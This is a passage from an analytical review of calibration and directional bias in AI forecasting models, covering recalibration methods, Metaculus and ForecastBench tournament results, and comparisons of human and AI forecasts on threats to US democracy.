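A warning about optimism had a larger effect in GPT-5.4, the one newer model for which Cho and Koshiyama report figures, lowering its average estimate by 3.6 points. They compare this with the model's score of +10 and conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias, but the score is based on the sum of two estimates, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If the warning lowered the estimates for failure as well as success, it made the model less inclined to rate anything as likely, without making it less optimistic.

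Combining several estimates can reduce random error, but it can't remove a lean that they all share. For example, in an experiment by Turtel and colleagues, taking the median of five separate forecasts from the untrained model improved its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179 but hardly changed its calibration error (0.110 to 0.107).

Five estimates in a single reply are even less useful, because the model generates the later ones with the earlier ones in its context. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this with six model setups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, which averaged 1.9%.

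Jhang registered 45 tests in advance. Eleven confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, but only one of those effects, an increase in error, was larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful. In a later experiment, asking for a weight with each estimate raised three measures of error by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 percentage points. Using the weights instead of a simple average made almost no difference, so the request itself had made the estimates worse.

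Statistical recalibration corrects the numbers after the model has answered. A common method, Platt scaling, replaces a probability *p* with *p*′, where

logit(*p*′) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*), and logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The analyst chooses *a* and *b* to fit a set of questions with known answers. A *b* below 1 pulls overconfident forecasts toward 50%, while *a* moves all forecasts up or down. For example, with *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 1, a forecast of 40% becomes 29%. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, adjusts only *b*. It leaves a 50% forecast at 50%, so it can correct overconfidence but not a general tilt toward yes.

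The choice of recalibration method made a large difference in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), which covers ratings of texts rather than forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence in its ratings of emotional arousal had a calibration error of 0.534. Platt scaling, fitted to 1,000 examples, reduced the error to 0.028, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.313. Temperature scaling had probably lowered the confidence as far as it could, to 50%, since 50% confidence in every rating would produce an error of 0.313 if about 19% of the ratings were right.

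Even Platt scaling can fail to correct pessimism. Suppose a model overestimates the probability of bad outcomes by 10 percentage points and underestimates the probability of good outcomes by the same amount. In an even mix of questions the two errors cancel on average, so a single correction for all questions would leave both in place. An analyst would have to label the outcomes as good or bad and fit a separate correction for each group. No one appears to have published such a correction for a language model.

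Recalibration is the strongest of the three remedies on current evidence, but it requires enough resolved questions similar to the new ones. Training on outcomes needs the same kind of data and can also improve how the model uses information. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls for comparing the two methods with the same model, data and computing budget.

### From post-training to valence

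Experiments have shown that post-training can change a model's confidence and which way its answers lean, and that it made Llama 3.1 extrapolate growth more strongly. There is also good evidence that reward models contribute to overconfidence, because changing the reward model changed the result. Differences between model families are the only basis for inferring that rewards for helpfulness make models lean toward answering yes, or that post-training removes an inherited threat bias.

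No study has tested whether post-training changes a model's estimates of bad outcomes relative to equally common good ones. Researchers could test this today on any open model whose developer has released the base version. They would give the base model and its post-trained versions the same resolved questions, half about good outcomes and half about bad ones, with matching base rates. They would ask about each outcome and its opposite, and report the signed error separately for good and bad outcomes.

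## What forecasting tournaments show about real events

The best AI forecasting systems now predict real events about as accurately as skilled people do. Their accuracy scores don't show whether they overestimate the chance of bad outcomes, because the scores don't measure the direction of an error. Where researchers have published the direction, models leaned toward "yes" in some tests and toward "no" in others. In one set of forecasts about threats to US democracy, where every "yes" is a bad outcome, some AI systems gave higher probabilities than the human forecasters and others gave lower ones.

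### How the tournaments work

Participants in a forecasting tournament give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, such as whether a company will file to sell shares by a certain date. The organisers score these forecasts once the outcomes are known. Tournaments therefore provide true answers, which don't exist for the invented students taking an exam in OptimismBench. A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 15% was right, but researchers can calculate a signed error over several hundred questions.

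Asking about an event before it happens also ensures that the model has not already read the answer. A faster method is pastcasting, in which researchers ask about past events and let the model search only documents written before them. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,417 such questions with a fixed collection of 15 million documents. The question set is large enough to detect a difference of 0.004 in the Brier score.

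The forecasting website Metaculus runs FutureEval, a tournament series that compares AI systems (bots) with people. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions without the bots seeing their answers. Metaculus combined the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, choosing the bots by their results on the remaining questions. On a yes/no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

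100 × ln(*b*/*h*),

where *b* is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability that the humans gave to it. If the bots gave the correct answer 60% and the professionals gave it 66%, the bots score −9.5.

The bot team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for summer 2026. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically reliable. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer.

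People and bots compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and a system from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the Cup before. With so few questions, luck strongly affects the exact order.

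### Parity with superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems could no longer be statistically distinguished from them on the institute's benchmark. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI. This result does not prove equal accuracy, and the institute acknowledges that its comparison depends on superforecasts it last collected in 2024.

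In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the announcement. It argued that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. It also cited the lead that Metaculus's professional forecasters had over bots. However, Wilson (2026) reported in September, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, that most of this lead had disappeared.

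Good Judgment's other objection is that the systems may be copying prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Some ForecastBench questions come from such markets, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the benchmark's entrants scored worse than the prices they were given. After allowing for the number of entrants tested, Dominus found that none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the prices.

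A model that copies human forecasts could pick up human alarm from them as well as from its training text. Good Judgment gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023. Traders quickly concluded that the US central bank would stop raising interest rates, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. A model that followed market prices would have repeated the traders' overreaction even if it had no pessimistic bias of its own.

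### What the scores leave out

The head-to-head score has the same limitation as the Brier score, since it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. It also doesn't reflect errors that both teams share. If the bots and the professionals both give a 30% chance to conflicts that break out 20% of the time, both teams are too pessimistic, but the bots' head-to-head score is zero. A tie with human experts is therefore evidence against pessimism in the bots only if the experts aren't pessimistic.

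The spring results could reflect bots overestimating rare events. Metaculus reports that the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but the overall result was close because many of the bots' wins were larger. This would happen if the professionals gave some unlikely events 2% and the bots gave them 5%. The bots would then score 100 × ln(0.95/0.98) = −3.1 when such an event didn't happen and 100 × ln(0.05/0.02) = +91.6 when it did. They would look alarmist about disasters, losing narrowly most of the time and occasionally winning by a lot. The published results don't show whether this happened, and better research by the bots on a few questions would produce the same pattern.

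A bot's instructions can also make it lean toward "yes" or "no". To compare models, Metaculus runs its own bots with the same prompt, which includes the reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". In most tournament questions the status quo means "no", so this advice should lower a model's forecasts for wars and peace agreements alike.

### Splitting the questions by harm

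To test whether a model is pessimistic, researchers could sort resolved questions by whether "yes" is the harmful answer and calculate the signed error for each group. The table shows four possible results if 12% of the events in each group happen.

| Average forecast, harmful events | Average forecast, harmless events | Signed errors, in points | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 18% | +6 and +6 | Yes-tilt |
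| 18% | 12% | +6 and 0 | Pessimism |
| 6% | 6% | −6 and −6 | No-tilt |
| 12% | 6% | 0 and −6 | Pessimism offset by a no-tilt |

A researcher who asked only about harmful events could not tell the first two models apart and would call the last one unbiased. Both groups need similar base rates so that any tendency to forecast too close to 50% affects them equally.

The test needs many questions, since chance affects how many events happen. With *n* independent questions in each group and a base rate of 12%, the standard error of the difference between the two signed errors is roughly

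√(2 × 0.12 × 0.88 / *n*).

With 50 questions in each group, the standard error of the difference is 6.5 percentage points, larger than the six-point difference between the groups in the second row. A six-point difference would be twice its standard error with about 235 questions in each group. The number of questions needed would be somewhat lower if the forecasts tracked the outcomes well, and higher if the questions were related.

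FutureEval is a good source for this comparison because its questions cover geopolitics, pandemics, nuclear risks and AI. Metaculus broke down the spring 2026 results by question format, but not by topic or by whether "yes" would be harmful. That season had 297 scored questions, so the comparison would require results from several seasons.

### Early models leaned both ways

Two studies from 2024 found biases in opposite directions. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues had 12 models forecast 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The average forecast was well above 50%, although the outcomes were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no". The researchers called this bias toward "yes" acquiescence.

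In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) found that PaLM 2, an older Google model, leaned toward "no". They used questions from an internal prediction market where Google employees trade a virtual currency. The main comparison covered 78 events still undecided on 1 August 2022, just after the model's training data ended. With a simple prompt, PaLM 2 had a better Brier score (0.122) than the market (0.133). Strategies that help human forecasters, such as starting from base rates or arguing both sides, made the model's score worse.

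The researchers suspected that the simple prompt did well because the model tended to give low numbers and most of the events did not happen. They therefore asked for the probability that each event would not happen. PaLM 2 gave an average probability of 25% that the events would happen and 60% that they would not, which adds up to about 86% instead of 100%.

Averaging the model's direct answer (25%) with the one implied by the reversed question (40%) cancels its tilt toward "no" and gives about 32%, almost the same as the market's average of 33%. The published scores for events that did and did not happen imply that about a quarter of them happened, so the tilt had brought the model's average forecast close to the true frequency. Without it, the model would have overestimated how often these events happened by about as much as the employees did.

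To avoid rewarding low forecasts in this way, Pratt and colleagues averaged the Brier score for events that happened with the score for events that did not. On this measure the market beat the model, 0.175 to 0.196. But the measure rewards forecasts that are too high. If every event has a 25% chance, a forecaster who correctly says 25% scores (0.5625 + 0.0625)/2 = 0.31, while one who says 50% gets a better score of 0.25. The market's higher forecasts therefore gave it an advantage, whether or not traders were better at telling which events would happen.

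The direction also depended on the prompt. PaLM 2 gave consistently higher probabilities when it had to write a rationale before answering. The questions covered Covid-19, finance, the technology industry and miscellaneous subjects, and the researchers did not separate harmful events from the rest.

### Shared errors in three models

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a more recent study, Spiro (2026) found that three newer models all leaned toward "yes". Spiro gave GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025, along with some background. The models had to answer each question with a single number and no explanation. On average, GPT-4o overestimated the chance of "yes" by 11.8 percentage points, Claude by 7.1 and Gemini by 14.0. All three were much less accurate than the Metaculus community's combined forecast.

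Some of the outcomes were probably in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions because all three models gave the correct answer with more than 95% confidence. Knowing an outcome makes a forecast more accurate, so the models' bias on events whose outcomes they didn't know may have been larger than these figures suggest.

The models also tended to make errors on the same questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which hardly changed when Spiro removed the flagged questions. Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise, and contrasts this correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people.

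A high correlation is less surprising than it seems, because the same outcome enters every model's error. If *p* is the forecast and *o* is the outcome (1 or 0), the error is *p* − *o*. Suppose two people choose their forecasts at random, with a standard deviation of 20 points, for events that happen 30% of the time. Their forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the events, but the correlation between their errors is

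0.21 / (0.21 + 0.04) = 0.84,

where 0.21 is the variance of the outcomes (0.3 × 0.7) and 0.04 is the variance of each person's forecasts (0.2²). The figure of 0.77 therefore doesn't show by itself that the models share a bias. The three positive signed errors are better evidence that they do.

Averaging the models would not remove this lean, just as combining several estimates from one model does not. Combining the three gives a signed error of (11.8 + 7.1 + 14.0)/3 = +11.0 points, which is worse than using Claude alone. It would not make the errors much less variable either. If *k* forecasters have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of *r* between each pair, the variance of their average error is

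σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

With three models and *r* = 0.77, averaging cuts the variance by only 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

Spiro also divided a smaller set of questions by topic. The table shows the results converted to percentage points, where a positive number means the forecasts were too high. The human column covers only questions that resolved before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

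| Topic | Questions (before / after ChatGPT) | Average error, three models | Average error, human forecasters before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 |
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 |

The overestimate was smallest for geopolitics, which includes wars and coups, whereas a strong threat bias should have put it near the top of the range. It was largest for technology, where "yes" often means that someone has achieved something, so the error there looks more like hype than fear. This evidence is indirect because a topic can include both good and bad events. Geopolitics includes peace agreements as well as invasions, and health includes new vaccines as well as epidemics.

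Spiro argues that the models inherited these errors from people, because the two sets of errors correlated at 0.87 across five topics for questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release. This is the most direct claim of inheritance in the forecasting research, but the evidence for it is weak. With only five topics, the correlation could have arisen by chance (p = 0.053), and for questions that resolved later it was −0.28. People and models were also judged against the same outcomes. Only 16 technology questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, and if unusually few of those events happened, both would have overestimated them without either having learned from the other.

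The lean toward "yes" agrees with Turtel and colleagues' finding that training a model on resolved questions mostly lowered its forecasts. Current forecasting systems normally search for news and reason step by step, but Spiro's models answered without doing either.

### Low forecasts from Claude Opus 4.6

In at least one newer system, the most noticeable errors were forecasts that were too low. The company FutureSearch had expert forecasters review 130 of the worst predictions that a Claude Opus 4.6 agent made on the pastcasting questions from Liptay and colleagues. The agent could do its own research before answering. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes cases where the agent found the right evidence but gave a probability that contradicted it.

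For example, one question asked whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent noted that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had typically drawn 1.22 times as many voters. This gives about 1.34 million. The agent dismissed the ratio as unstable and put the chance at 25%, but more than two million people voted.

FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* describes a second kind of error, in which an agent considers only the most extreme version of an event, correctly judges it unlikely, and gives the same low probability to the event as a whole. When asked whether the United States would carry out a drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela by the end of 2025, the agent discussed air defences and the number of troops needed for an invasion, and answered 15%. In December, a CIA drone hit an empty dock there.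 The error led the agent to underestimate the chance of military action, whereas catastrophizing in people means assuming that the worst will happen.

The table lists the main examples from the two articles, with a rough judgment of whether "yes" would be good or bad news for most people affected.

| Event, by the end of 2025 | Agent's forecast | Did it happen? | "Yes" would be |
|---|---|---|---|
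| US drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela | 15% | Yes | Bad |
| Argentine peso loses at least 8% of its value | 85% | No | Bad |
| UN Security Council adopts a ceasefire resolution | 8% | Yes | Good |
| Israel and Lebanon announce direct talks | 3% | Yes | Good |
| US and Venezuelan governments confirm direct contact | 10% | Yes | Good |
| UN inspection at an Iranian nuclear site other than Bushehr | 7% | Yes | Good |
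| More than 1.3 million votes in New York's mayoral election | 25% | Yes | Neutral |

The agent underestimated all four good events and overestimated one of the two bad ones. These proportions are not evidence that its forecasts are pessimistic in general, because FutureSearch chose the examples from the agent's worst predictions to illustrate particular mistakes. A habit of giving low probabilities to any change would explain six of the seven examples. FutureSearch has also found that Opus 4.6 agents expect past patterns to repeat more often than they do, which would have a similar effect. Neither article gives the agent's signed error over all the questions, so it is unclear whether its forecasts were too low on average.

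### Threats to US democracy

The most detailed comparison of human and AI forecasts on harmful events is *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. It compares forecasts from political scientists, the Metaculus community and three AI systems run by the companies Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. The questions come from a list of possible events that would damage democracy, such as the president suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. Each question appears twice, once for 2025–2026 and once for 2027–2028.

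The AI systems' forecasts differed. For 2027–2028, FutureSearch gave the events an average probability of 42%, compared with 34% for Mantic and 31% for Preseen. FutureSearch gave an 87% probability that attackers outside government would murder or try to murder at least two judges or legislators, compared with 27% for Preseen.

Bright Line Watch lists all four forecasts for 14 of the 2027–2028 questions. These questions cover the events that people and AI systems both consider most likely and those on which they disagree most, so the averages below don't represent the full set.

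| Forecaster | Average forecast, 14 questions |
|---|---|
| FutureSearch | 70.5% |
| Metaculus community | 63.9% |
| Mantic | 58.1% |
| Preseen | 51.6% |

The Metaculus community and the median AI forecast differed by at least 20 percentage points on eight questions, and the human forecasters were more alarmed on five of them. They gave a 45% chance that the president or another official would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order, while the AI forecasts ranged from 11% to 17%. The AI systems gave higher probabilities that losing candidates would refuse to concede and that candidates in close races would not hold debates.

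People were also gloomier about the overall state of democracy. The political scientists rated it at 60 out of 100 in July 2026. Metaculus forecasters expected this rating to fall to 51 by the end of the year, while Mantic and FutureSearch each expected 56.

The forecasts for 2025–2026 are harder to interpret because some AI systems gave high probabilities that could look like alarm, when their research had led them to conclude that the event had already happened. One question asked whether any state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics. Metaculus forecasters said 3%, Mantic said 5%, and Preseen said 98% because it read the evidence and the question's rules differently. Bright Line Watch did not find that evidence sufficient. Preseen and FutureSearch were right on another question, which asked whether a senior military leader would enter politics. They said 100% and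 99% because they had found that a recently retired vice admiral was running for Congress. Metaculus forecasters had missed this and said 7%.

The forecasters also answered at different times. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates Mantic's forecasts to 16 June and the Metaculus figures to 11 August, with the others in between. Some of the differences may reflect news that only the later forecasters could have seen.

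### Correcting the experts' pessimism

The political scientists' earlier forecasts were too high, so Bright Line Watch adjusts new ones. It fits a curve to the earlier forecasts and their outcomes, then uses the curve to convert each new forecast. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) gives several examples from September 2025.

| Event | Experts' forecast | After correction |
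|---|---|---|
| President suspends habeas corpus | 50% | 14% |
| President invokes the Insurrection Act | 65% | 30% |
| US authorities send a citizen to a prison abroad | 70% | 41% |
| Government alters or delays economic data | 80% | 65% |

Bright Line Watch calls this a correction for pessimism, but it would also be needed if the experts overestimated the chance of any event, good or bad. All the events they forecast would harm democracy, so we can't tell from the record whether they would also overestimate equally rare good ones. The 2025 correction was based on events during Donald Trump's first term, so it could be too strong if such events have become more common since.

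One event in that survey is a reason not to assume that the lowest forecast is the most sensible. In September 2025, the corrected expert forecast gave a 53% chance that the government would try to revoke someone's citizenship for conduct after naturalisation, and Metaculus forecasters gave 60%. Mantic, an AI system, gave this harm a lower probability, 18%, and it later occurred. Bright Line Watch suggests that forecasters who rely on historical base rates gave low probabilities because such events had been rare in the United States. A single event can't show whether 18% was unreasonable.

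By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events tracked for 2025–2026 had happened. They included the five that Metaculus forecasters considered most likely and two that they had given only 7% and 13%. These results can't yet show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, because a question resolves "yes" as soon as the event happens but usually can't resolve "no" until the period ends on 31 December. So any forecaster who gave less than 100% will seem to have underestimated the chances of the events that have resolved so far.

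Even the final results will reveal only large errors in a forecaster's average. If 37 independent events each had a 30% chance, the share that happened would vary by about 7.5 percentage points through luck alone, so the average forecast would have to be off by roughly 15 points to be distinguishable from luck. For the six events on which Bright Line Watch asked both the political scientists and the AI systems, it would have to be off by about 37 points. These events are also far from independent, because the decisions of one administration affect many of them.
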